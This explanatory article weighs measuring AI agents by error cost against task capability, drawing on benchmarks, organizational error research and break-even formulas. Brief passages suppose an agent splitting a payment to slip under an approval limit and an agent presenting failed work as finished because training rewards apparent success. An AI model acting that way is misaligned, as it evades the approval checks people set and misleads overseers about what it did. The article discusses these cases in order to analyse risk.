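# Should AI progress be measured by error cost or by task capability?

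## What does it mean to measure AI by its capability or by the cost of its errors?

Capability and error cost are two ways of measuring progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Capability is what a system can do, and researchers usually report it as the share of test tasks the system completes or the difficulty of those it can manage. Error cost is the expected loss from a system's mistakes. It equals how often the system makes mistakes multiplied by the average loss from each one, including repairs and harm to other people.

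The choice between the two measures matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by using tools and acting on files, accounts or other systems. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent may send a mistaken payment before anyone looks. Most published figures on AI progress still measure capability. A rival view holds that the value and safety of agents now depend more on how often they make costly mistakes, how bad those mistakes are and whether anyone notices in time than on capability.

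This view has come up now partly because capability tests are running short of hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, says that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in its narrow cybersecurity set, which take people up to 12 hours. Harder tests are expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would cost more than a million dollars.

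Companies are slow to let agents act alone. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reported that 90% of surveyed companies wanted to move toward autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported on surveys of agent-using organizations by the news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of them either let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone or were building toward that within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. The August survey had 140 self-selected respondents, who were not the same people as in July, so the drop may not hold for the wider market.

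Other figures suggest less caution. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. The surveys can be reconciled, because a firm can let an agent do small things freely and keep a person in charge of the rest. In VentureBeat's August survey, 32% of agent-using firms already allowed unreviewed changes, and they did so for specific low-risk agents or changes.

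Plumb notes that the survey does not establish why firms grew more careful. One of its results is relevant, though. Among respondents whose organizations test AI agents and features before release, 61% had seen at least one pass the internal tests and then cause a customer-facing failure within the past year.

### How a capability score is made

To make a capability score, researchers collect a set of tasks, define what counts as a pass, run the agent on each task and average the results. An agent that passes 900 attempts out of 1,000 has a success rate, *p*, of 0.9. Many agents do better with more time or computing power, so testers typically report the score at a fixed budget, as METR explains in a review of capability metrics.

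Averaging results across tasks discards information. METR suggests that a pass rate could be an adequate summary if either all tasks are equally valuable or their order of difficulty is the same for all agents. Even then, the score counts every failure as zero, whatever the agent did along the way. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize the usual practice of reporting mean task success for this reason in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The mean cannot distinguish a harmless formatting error from the deletion of files, or an agent that always fails on the same known tasks from one that fails at random. An agent can also pass despite making a harmful error. For example, it might book the right flight but send a customer's passport details to the wrong address, and a rule that checks only the booking would record a success.

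Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can rank AI systems but cannot show how much better one is than another, just as scoring six out of ten on a maths test does not make someone 50% better at maths than a classmate who scored four.

A time horizon is a capability score given as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is estimated. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent itself may finish them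 much faster or run for longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cautions that tenfold increases need not be equal gains, since moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Because a time horizon is calculated from passes and failures, it gives no more information than a pass rate about the damage an agent did when it failed.

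### Errors, violations and failures

The terms for describing that damage come from research on organizations. Psych Safety summarizes the definitions in *Errors in Organizations*, a review of that research by Lei, Naveh and Novikov (2016). An error is an unintended and potentially avoidable deviation from a goal or standard. A violation is a deliberate breach of a rule. A failure is a bad outcome, which an error may or may not cause.

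Suppose a company has an AI agent pay its suppliers, and the agent makes an error by misreading an invoice for $1,200 and ordering a payment of $12,000. If the bank rejects the payment because the account is short of funds, the error causes no failure. If the payment goes through and the supplier will not return the excess, the error causes a failure. The severity of that failure, meaning how much harm the error did, is $10,800 plus the staff time spent trying to recover the money. A company can also suffer a loss when the agent has made no error, such as when a supplier goes bankrupt after the agent has correctly paid it a deposit.

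Suppose the company requires approval for payments above $5,000, and the agent splits a $9,000 payment in two to get under the limit. If a human clerk did this, it would be a violation. In *A New Look at Errors*, Hofmann and Frese (2011) distinguish violations from errors by intention, but they also consider a driver who speeds to catch a flight. The driver means to speed but not to crash, and usually thinks a crash is unlikely. On their account, the harm that follows a violation is often the result of an error, so it can count toward error cost even when the violation was deliberate. But if an agent intended the harm, counting the damage as the result of a mistake would hide what had gone wrong. Intention is also harder to establish for software than for a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using "violation" for any breach of a set constraint, intended or not, which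 is a broader definition than organizational researchers use.

The basic formula for error cost is short:

error cost = number of errors × average cost per error

To forecast a loss, one uses the expected number of errors instead of the actual number. If each failed task contains exactly one error and successful tasks contain none, the expected error cost per task is (1 − *p*) times the average cost of an error. That average includes errors that somebody catches early, which may cost almost nothing, and errors that do their full damage. Rabanser and colleagues base their safety score on the same product, the probability of a violation times its expected severity, which they take from a standard 1981 definition of risk.

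### Two agents and 1,000 tasks

Two hypothetical agents each attempt the same 1,000 tasks. Agent A succeeds on 90%, and each failure costs $10 to fix. Agent B succeeds on 98%, and 19 of its 20 failures also cost $10 each, but the other causes $100,000 in damage.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 98% |
| Failed tasks | 100 | 20 |
| Average cost per failure | $10 | $5,009.50 |
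| Total error cost | $1,000 | $100,190 |
| Error cost per task | $1 | about $100 |

B has a fifth as many failures as A, so it is clearly the better agent by success rate, but its errors cost about a hundred times as much. B's errors would still cost more than A's if its one bad failure were far less expensive, as long as that failure cost more than $810.

A test could easily miss B's costly failure. If the failure has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring on each task, a test of 100 tasks will miss it about nine times in ten, and a test of 1,000 tasks will miss it more than a third of the time. When it does occur, it counts in the pass rate as one failed task among many. The part of an expected loss that comes from rare and very large losses is usually called tail risk.

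The scale used to score severity can also change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues weight a low-severity violation at 0.25, a medium one at 0.5 and a high one at 1. If every failure in the example counts as a violation, with the $10 failures graded low and the $100,000 failure graded high, A's risk is 0.025 and B's is about 0.006, so B again ranks ahead of A. The larger loss is ten thousand times the smaller one, but the scale gives it only four times the weight. Rabanser and colleagues do keep safety out of their overall reliability average, because averaging would hide rare catastrophes.

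### What is in dispute

Three claims about error cost are easy to confuse but need different support: that it matters, that it matters more than capability, and that it should replace capability as the headline measure of AI progress.

The example is almost enough to show that error cost matters. Anyone who had to pay for B's errors would want to know how much they cost before choosing B.

Whether error cost matters more than capability depends on the work. B completes 80 more tasks than A, and its errors cost $99,190 more, so B is the better choice once each completed task is worth more than about $1,240. A is much better for sorting routine email. For engineering jobs worth $5,000 each, B is much better despite the $100,000 loss, provided that whoever collects the gains also bears the losses. Anyone claiming that errors now matter more in general would have to show that much of the work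 people want to give to agents resembles sorting email, or that the large losses tend to fall on people other than those who gain.

The claim that error cost should replace capability as the headline measure is stronger still. An agent that declines every task has an error cost of zero, so a ranking by error cost alone would put an idle system at the top. Someone could also accept that error cost matters more than capability in most jobs and still prefer capability as the headline measure because it is easier to measure or compare. Some of the best-known critics of capability scores do not call for replacing them. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a plain-language post on their research, ask developers to report reliability "alongside accuracy, not instead of it". Their definition of reliability is broader than error cost and covers how consistently, robustly and predictably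 a system performs, as well as how limited the harm is when it fails.

People also want different things from a measure, and the main purposes are deciding what to deploy, tracking research progress and foreseeing danger.

A bank deciding whether to deploy an agent wants to know what it stands to gain and lose by using the agent on its own work, under its own checks. For the same agent, the answer can depend on those checks. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes nine tasks in ten, with no way to predict which ones it will get wrong. It could make a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but it would be unacceptable working alone.

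Researchers who track AI progress need a measure they can compare across years and laboratories. The financial cost of errors is hard to compare this way, because the cost of deleting a database depends on whose database it is. Capability scores are easier to compare, though people disagree about what they show. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on benchmark results greatly overstate the length of task that agents can manage in real work inside OpenAI and Google. His objection concerns how well the tests represent real work, and one could accept it fully without concluding that error cost should replace capability as the measure.

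A system's best performance may matter more than its average performance for foreseeing danger. Lewis contrasts steering an aircraft, where perhaps only the last fraction of a percent of accuracy matters, with making scientific breakthroughs, where any success could be transformative. Dangerous abilities can resemble the breakthroughs. An agent that could break into a power grid once in twenty attempts would score 5% on a test of that skill, which would be alarming, but its error cost in ordinary office work would not reveal the ability. Agents can also do great harm by accident, however, and the frequency and severity of their errors are the relevant measures of that risk.

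## What has research on organizations found about errors?

Researchers have spent decades studying how companies, hospitals and airlines deal with mistakes. Some favor error prevention, which means stopping mistakes through rules, routines, training and audits. Others favor error management, which means accepting that some mistakes will happen anyway, catching them early and limiting their consequences. Psych Safety describes this split as the central division in the 2016 review by Lei, Naveh and Novikov, which covers about 65 studies from 25 years. Supporters of prevention tend to see errors as purely bad, while supporters of error management, including the psychologists Michael Frese and Nina Keith, also see them as feedback.

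In *Organizational Error Management Culture and Its Impact on Performance*, van Dyck, Frese and colleagues (2005) give two everyday examples of error management: the undo function in software and the containment shell around a nuclear power plant. Both reduce the harm from errors without making them less frequent. They recommend that organizations use prevention as a first line of defense and error management as a second, since nobody can eliminate errors completely.

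A success rate mostly measures prevention, because it gives no credit for catching a failure early. Error cost reflects both.

### How an error turns into a loss

The harm an error causes depends on whether someone detects it, whether the damage grows, and whether people learn enough to prevent a repeat.

Errors often go unnoticed even when many people could catch them. Psych Safety's summary of *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a 1996 hospital study by Amy Edmondson, describes a nurse who found a bag of the wrong drug hanging beside a heart surgery patient. At least six health professionals had shared responsibility for the patient between the prescription and the discovery. Edmondson considers the failures to notice the mistake as critical as the mistake itself.

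An undetected error can do more damage the longer it lasts. Bell and Kozlowski (2011), in *Collective Failure*, recount how NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter. The manufacturer supplied thruster data in English units, but the navigation team treated them as metric and so underestimated the thrusters' effect by a factor of 4.45. Nobody corrected the mistake during the nine-and-a-half-month flight, and the spacecraft entered the Martian atmosphere too low.

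Attempts to fix an error can also make things worse. During a landing in 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines flight accidentally pressed a button that raised the engines to take-off thrust. The crew's efforts to recover put the plane into a steep climb. It stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to Psych Safety, the 2016 review found that responding too quickly or too slowly can cause further errors.

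Catching more errors can save almost as much money as making fewer. Suppose an error costs $10 if someone catches it in time and $1,000 if nobody does. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of errors that people or systems catch before they do their full damage. With 100 errors and a detection rate of 80%, the total cost is $20,800. Halving the number of errors would reduce it to $10,400, and raising the detection rate to 90% would reduce it to $10,900. Detection only saves money if someone can still stop or reverse the damage, as a bank sometimes can by recalling a payment. A company can't recall customer data once strangers have copied it.

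### Do firms that manage errors well perform better?

Van Dyck and colleagues tested whether firms that handle errors well also tend to be more successful businesses. They asked managers to rate 17 statements about how people in their firm talk about errors, share what they know about them, help each other when something goes wrong, and detect and correct mistakes. The researchers averaged the ratings to score each firm on what they call "error management culture."

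The first study covered 350 managers in 65 medium-sized Dutch firms. Firms that scored higher on error management culture did better on two measures, after adjustments for age, size and industry. One was the managers' own rating of how well their firm had met its goals and how it compared with its competitors. The standardized coefficient was 0.42, which means that a firm one standard deviation higher in error management culture was rated, on average, 0.42 standard deviations higher. The other was a consultancy's rating of a firm's chances of financial survival, which was available for only 25 firms. The coefficient for that rating was 0.51.

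The second study covered 165 managers in 47 German firms. The coefficient was 0.58 for the managers' ratings of performance and 0.27 for return on assets, a standard measure of profitability, adjusted for the previous year's return. Van Dyck and colleagues calculate that a one-standard-deviation improvement in culture would raise a manufacturer's return on assets from 7.7% to 10%.

That calculation assumes that the culture causes the profits, which the data cannot establish. The German managers answered the survey in the fall of 1998 and the profits were for the whole of that year, so the firms had earned most of the money before the survey. Managers at a prosperous firm may find it easier to be relaxed about mistakes. The same managers rated culture and performance, so optimists could have pushed up both scores. This might help explain why the German coefficient for rated performance was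 twice the one for profitability.

Neither study counted errors or measured what they cost, so the link between handling errors better and losing less remains a theory. The errors that managers described were fairly ordinary, and none directly concerned safety. One firm, for example, had printed 3 million letters with addresses that did not fit the envelope windows. The results are decent evidence that firms which handle everyday mistakes well tend to do better, but they provide little evidence about preventing disasters.

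### Why better teams can record more errors

Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing patient charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They included errors that could have caused harm but did not. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 recorded errors per thousand patient-days.

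Edmondson found the opposite of what she expected. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match. Her explanation is that the number of recorded errors depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Staff in the better-led units may just have been more open about their errors.

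Some of Edmondson's other results support this. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error rates, except for one unit. Edmondson also separated the errors by how the investigators had learned of them. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, but for those that also turned up in the chart reviews, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. If the better-led units had really made many more errors, one would expect the charts to show it more clearly.

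Edmondson's study shows that a count of reported errors is hard to interpret. A unit that makes 20 errors and reports 18 would appear to make more errors than one that makes 40 and reports 10. The study does not show that open teams make fewer mistakes, because it covered only eight units and, as Edmondson acknowledges, she could not separate actual errors from detected ones.

Aviation shows the same effect more clearly. According to Psych Safety's summary of *Organizational Errors*, pilots in the United States reported many more near misses when the reporting system was free of blame. When the law changed so that the authorities could use reports to punish pilots, the number of reports fell sharply. Pilots were probably withholding reports, since flying is unlikely to have become that much safer so suddenly.

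The same problem will affect the use of incident reports to compare AI agents. A company that logs everything its agents do and encourages customers to complain could easily report more errors than a careless competitor.

### When the organization is at fault

Some errors have more to do with the conditions people work in than with the people who make them. *Organizational Errors* (Carroll, Goodman and colleagues, 2011) defines an organizational error as one in which several people deviate from the organization's rules in a way that could harm it. Psych Safety adds that the organization's own conditions must be the main cause.

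The main example comes from an American hospital group. In 2001, staff at an affiliated hospital gave two infants an overdose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Both survived, and the group responded by storing different concentrations separately and training staff to verify doses. Five years later, five nurses independently gave six infants a thousand times the correct dose over a single weekend, and three of the infants died. Because five nurses made the same error, retraining one of them could not have solved the problem.

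The likely explanation is that the new precautions worked for years and, because nothing went wrong, people gradually checked less carefully. The lapse was what the psychologist James Reason called a latent error, which does no harm until something else triggers it. AI agents can involve latent errors too. A company might give an agent permission to delete records, even though the agent never needs to delete any. This could be harmless for a year, until the agent misreads an instruction and deletes records by mistake. A test of the agent's success rate would probably not reveal the unnecessary permission.

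A long period without accidents can be misleading. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about AI companies. The title refers to a process in which an organization gradually accepts a practice that violates its safety norms because nothing terrible has happened yet. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen erosion in the seals of its rocket boosters, but each successful flight made the next one easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies make a similar mistake when they treat a release without incident as proof that both the model and the tests were good. They concede that the evidence would also fit companies that are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. Their point about inference still seems right, because a rare disaster may not occur during a quiet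 period after a release, just as it may not occur during a short test.

### Can good organization prevent disasters?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that catastrophic failures are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. The parts of a complex system can interact in ways nobody anticipated, and if the system is also tightly coupled, trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Perrow's best-known example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken idea of what was happening inside the reactor.

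High-reliability theorists are more hopeful. They study organizations that do dangerous and complex work with very few accidents, and they try to identify what these organizations have in common. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, list the five usual principles:

- Look for possible failures before they become serious.
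- Be reluctant to accept simple explanations.
- Pay attention to what is happening on the front line.
- Build the ability to contain errors and recover from them.
- In a crisis, defer to whoever knows most, regardless of rank.

Much of the dispute is about whether people can catch errors fast enough in a tightly coupled system. For example, a high-reliability theorist sees a backup safety system as another chance to stop an accident. Someone who agrees with Perrow may reply that the backup also adds complexity, which creates new ways for the system to fail.

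The historical record has not settled the argument, because both sides can explain whatever happens. If an organization goes thirty years without a disaster, a pessimist can say that its accident has not happened yet, and if it then has one, an optimist can say that it had stopped following the principles. Barkett and colleagues suggest that both structure and behavior mattered at Three Mile Island, where operators had grown used to handling small anomalies without reporting or analyzing them.

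For ordinary errors, some evidence supports combining the approaches. Psych Safety cites a study of hospital nursing units by Vogus and Sutcliffe. Units that combined standard care procedures with the habits of high-reliability organizations had fewer medication errors than units that relied on either alone. However, the study counted errors that staff had reported, so Edmondson's warning applies to it.

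The two theories suggest different additions to a measure of AI errors. If Perrow is right, an agent's error rate is a poor guide to the risk of disaster, and a company also needs to know what the agent is connected to and how quickly its mistakes can spread. If the high-reliability theorists are right, near misses deserve close attention even though they do no harm, because they show where a serious failure could occur. The two additions are compatible, and a cautious company would want both.

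### The price of avoiding errors

Errors can also be useful. Keith and Frese's *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* combined 24 studies with 2,183 participants in total. This training gives people little guidance, lets them explore and encourages them to make mistakes and learn from them. The studies compared it with training that did not encourage errors, often step-by-step instructions.

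People who had been free to make mistakes during training did better on average by 0.44 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.80 on new tasks that differed in structure from the training tasks, plausibly because instructions for one task may not help much with another, while recovering from mistakes gives people practice at solving unfamiliar problems. The results varied a lot, though. In one study of electronic searching, people who followed a set procedure did better by about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

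Mistakes in a training room do little harm, so these results do not justify tolerating mistakes in an intensive care unit. But they suggest that an organization can lose something by trying to eliminate all errors everywhere. Van Dyck and colleagues argue similarly about innovation, saying that people who expect punishment for mistakes are less likely to experiment or take the initiative. In *Coping with errors in organizations*, Naveh and Lei (2019) set the goal of reducing the harm from errors while keeping the opportunities for learning and innovation.

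One study in the 2016 review found that teams made more errors when they gave safety a high priority and also strongly emphasized active learning, apparently because the two goals conflicted.

This is a reason to prefer error cost to a count of errors. An engineer who tries ten designs in a simulator and breaks nine has made many errors but lost only a little simulator time. Error cost still leaves out what the engineer learned, which could be worth far more than that time.

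### Do these findings apply to AI agents?

The most basic findings should carry over to AI agents. If a clerk or an agent pays an invoice twice, the loss in either case depends on how soon someone notices and whether the supplier returns the money. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies systems safety engineering to AI, criticizes approaches that confuse safety with improved functionality. Systems safety engineers look for conditions that could lead to a loss, then either design them out or add controls that return the system to normal. An agent that succeeds more often may still lack these controls.

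*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws on Perrow's theory but warns that applying it to a particular use of AI requires an account of the relevant interactions. The same model can be loosely coupled to the rest of a business when it drafts emails for someone to review, and tightly coupled when it edits a database that other agents act on immediately.

Xian and colleagues want to build the high-reliability principles into agents. For coding agents, they suggest giving the largest reward when the whole program runs successfully and having several agents review the critical code. They also warn that a group of agents cannot simply copy the structure of a human organization. One reason is that agents may be much more alike than human colleagues are.

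Having several people check something works best when they make different mistakes. If three reviewers each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

Copies of one model can come uncomfortably close to the second case. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open model bet on the answers to questions. The correlation between the errors of any two copies averaged about 0.70. To convert this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters, they used the formula

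effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *N* is the number of copies and *ρ* is the correlation. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 copies barely helped, and the ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. Mixing two families of models raised the effective number to about 2.3. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be in other work.

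Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although some answers may have leaked into the training data.

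Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that there is no neutral way to say when models agree too much. The answer depends on which models and questions one includes and how much agreement one would expect from independent models. For example, even unrelated models will tend to fail together on very hard questions. This matters when deciding why models share errors, but for a company that uses one model to check another, shared errors are a problem whatever the reason.

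They also weaken some designs based on high-reliability theory. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats consensus among several AI agents as a form of deferring to expertise. That is reasonable if the agents bring different knowledge, but near-identical agents could agree because they all made the same mistake. The five nurses in the heparin case show that people can have this problem too, but copies of a model have it by default.

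Error management needs time between a mistake and its consequences. The Mars Climate Orbiter team had months, but an AI agent can make a mistake and take dozens of further actions based on it within minutes, so a human reviewer may catch the error too late. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that bad behavior can also spread faster among agents that are too closely connected and too alike. But software can check an agent's actions as quickly as the agent takes them, and a company can impose a delay before any irreversible action.

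An agent has no career to protect, so it lacks a nurse's reason to hide a mistake. Its reports can still be unreliable, because it may not have detected the error, or because training that rewards apparent success could encourage it to present failed work as finished. Xian and colleagues include covert actions among the things that monitoring needs to detect. The people around the agent can also fear blame. An employee who persuaded the company to buy an agent may not want to report that it deleted a customer's files, so Edmondson's finding still applies to any error count that depends on such reports.

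A nurse who nearly gives the wrong drug will probably remember it, but an agent may repeat its mistake the next day unless someone stores a record of it, changes the agent's instructions or uses the case in training. However, a correction can reach every copy of the agent at once, while a hospital has to train each nurse separately. Xian and colleagues note that agents can share a long-term memory, which has no exact equivalent in human organizations. More agents than people can therefore learn from a single error. Developers can also often get the lesson with little harm, for example by letting an agent delete a practice database a thousand times before they give it access to a real one.

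## When is an AI agent worth using, given what its errors cost?

An AI agent is worth using on a task if the value of what it gets right exceeds the cost of running it, checking its work and dealing with its mistakes. Suppose a company has an agent attempt one task. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and a success is worth *V*. Whatever happens, the company pays *c* to run the agent and *v* to check the result. If the agent fails, the check catches the error with probability *d*, and the company pays *R* to repair it. Otherwise the company misses the error and loses *L*. The expected value of handing over the task is

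value = *pV* − *c* − *v* − (1 − *p*)*K*

where *K* = *dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*

*K* is the average cost of a failure, so (1 − *p*)*K* is the expected error cost of the task. The formula assumes that a failed task earns nothing even after the repair, and that the company would otherwise leave the task undone. *L* should include any damage an error can do to later tasks, as well as harm to other people, even if the company never has to pay for that harm.

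To find the success rate at which the company breaks even, set the value to zero and collect the terms that contain *p*:

*p*(*V* + *K*) = *c* + *v* + *K*

break-even success rate = (*c* + *v* + *K*) / (*V* + *K*)

Suppose a success is worth $100, running the agent costs $1 and checking its work costs $10. The check catches 80% of errors, and each repair costs $50. If a missed error costs $5,000, the average failure costs 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $5,000 = $1,040. The break-even success rate is then (1,040 + 11)/(1,040 + 100), or about 92%. If a missed error costs only $50, the average failure also costs $50, and the break-even rate drops to 61/150, or about 41%.

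An agent that succeeds 80% of the time would therefore lose the company $139 per task in the first job and gain it $59 per task in the second, even though its capability score would be 80% in both.

*L* is often the hardest of these numbers to estimate because the worst errors are rare. It can be easier to calculate the value of *L* at which the decision would change. With a success rate of 95% and the other figures unchanged, the agent is worth using if a missed error costs less than $8,200 on average. A manager may be able to judge whether the average is below that without knowing the exact figure.

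### Which improvement is worth the most?

The task is worth $32 if the agent succeeds 95% of the time and each missed error costs $5,000. The company could raise that value by using an agent that succeeds more often, catching more errors or limiting the damage from the errors it misses.

| Change | Average cost of a failure (*K*) | Value per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,040 | $32.00 |
| Success rate rises from 95% to 97% | $1,040 | $54.80 |
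| Detection rate rises from 80% to 90% | $545 | $56.75 |
| Loss from a missed error falls from $5,000 to $2,500 | $540 | $57.00 |

The three improvements are worth about the same, though the first removes only two-fifths of the failures, while the second halves the number of missed errors and the third halves the loss from each. Halving the failures, by raising the success rate to 97.5%, would make the task worth $60.50, more than either of the other two improvements, because it also produces more finished work. However, a company that rents its model from a developer can do little about the success rate, and may find it much easier to cap the size of the agent's payments.

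Each percentage point of success is worth (*V* + *K*)/100, which is $11.40 in this example. Of that, $1 comes from completing more tasks and $10.40 from having fewer failures. If a missed error cost only $50, a percentage point would be worth $1.50, and $1 of that would come from completing more tasks. The larger *K* is relative to *V*, the greater the share of the gain that comes from avoiding failures.

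The success rate appears in both *pV* and (1 − *p*)*K*, so a more capable agent also has a lower error cost if nothing else changes. But a new agent can fail less often and do more damage when it fails. An agent with a 97% success rate would be worth less than the original one if its average failure cost more than $1,800.

When failures are very expensive, the tolerable failure rate falls almost in proportion as their cost rises. In the example, the tolerable rate is about 7.8% when a missed error costs $5,000, and it would be about 0.9% if a missed error cost $50,000. Engineers sometimes count reliability in "nines", where 99% success is two nines, 99.9% is three, and each extra nine cuts the error rate tenfold. A tenfold increase in the cost of a failure therefore requires roughly one more nine.

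METR points out that raising an agent's success rate from 95% to 100% can be worth much more than raising it from 40% to 45%. The formula gives every percentage point the same value, but a company gains that value only if it uses the agent. At $5,000 per missed error, success rates of 40% and 45% are both far below the break-even rate, so a sensible company would use neither agent and the improvement is worth nothing to it. Going from 95% to 100% would be worth $57, plus the $10 the company could save by no longer checking.

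A company can also use the formula to decide whether checking is worth its cost. If it stopped checking the 95% agent's work in the $5,000 case, it would save $10 per task but miss every error, and the agent's value would fall from $32 per task to a loss of $156. In the $50 case, an error costs the same whether or not it is caught, so checking wastes $10 per task.

### What does a successful result cost?

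Even when an agent's expected value is positive, the company may make more by hiring a person. Suppose a person could do the task without error for $50. The company would keep $50 of the $100, more than the $32 it expects from the agent. The agent is the better choice only if the person would charge more than $68.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, compare models with people in a similar way. Their measure is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

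cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / success rate

A model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so its cost-of-pass, the expected cost of one correct answer, is 20 cents. Erol and colleagues also estimated what an expert would charge for each problem and assumed that users would choose whichever was cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, small models cost the least. For problems from the AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, the average cost was $15.33 when users could choose between an expert and the small model Llama-3.1-8B. It was $2.03 when they could choose between an expert and OpenAI's o3-mini, which costs more per unit of text but solves many more problems. These results are from early 2025, and costs were falling. On one set of mathematics problems, the cost had been halving about every 2.6 months.

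Cost-of-pass is better than pass rate for choosing a model to solve mathematics problems. It combines price and success in one figure, and a wrong answer to a practice problem does no harm because the user can discard it and try again.

The measure counts every failure as an attempt that wasted some money. But if an agent emails a customer's medical records to a stranger, a second attempt will not undo the first. Trying again also requires someone to know that the first attempt failed, and the published results leave out the cost of checking.

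Erol and colleagues demonstrate the weakness themselves. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer multiple-choice science questions at random. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so the expected cost of a correct answer is four times the cost of a guess. By this measure, guessing was almost 40,000 times better than the best model answering normally, at about $0.0002 per question compared with $8.07.

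One remedy they suggest is to add penalties for failed attempts, and they explain how checking costs and losses could also go into the formula. They leave all of these out of their main results. With them, the average cost of a success would be

[*c* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*K*] / *p*

For the 95% agent in the $5,000 example, this comes to about $66, while the ordinary cost-of-pass is $1.05. A random guesser that is right a quarter of the time would cost about $3,160 per success, even if its guesses are free. An agent is worth using when the full cost of a success is below *V*, which gives the same break-even rate as before.

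The price of running an agent is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of research on what agents cost and achieve, Liu and Li (2026) note that deleting data or writing incorrect information to a file can cause disproportionate harm while using few tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. They recommend recording risk separately from money and computing resources.

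Even the full formula uses averages, so it treats a certain loss of $50 and a 1% chance of losing $5,000 as equal. Erol and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own measure. A small firm that one large loss could bankrupt should want a wider margin than the break-even rate provides.

### GDPval and the cost of an expert's time

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the cost of using AI at work, because it includes the time people spend reviewing and redoing a model's output. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. A sample task in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* is to draw a one-page stage plan showing where each of a touring band's musicians, microphones and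 speakers goes.

Experts in the relevant occupation graded the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public by comparing a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average and ended in a win, a tie or a loss for the model. The judgments were partly a matter of taste, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated how much a professional could save by trying a model first. The professional reviews the model's work and, if it is not good enough, does the whole job personally. If *w* is the model's win rate and *H* is what the job costs when the professional does it alone, the expected cost is

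*c* + *v* + (1 − *w*)*H*

The formula for time is the same, with minutes in place of dollars. On average, the professional needed 404 minutes, worth $361 at typical wages, to do a task and 109 minutes, worth $86, to review the model's attempt. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so the expected cost of trying it was about $307: $86 for the review, $220 for redoing failed work and 76 cents for running the model.

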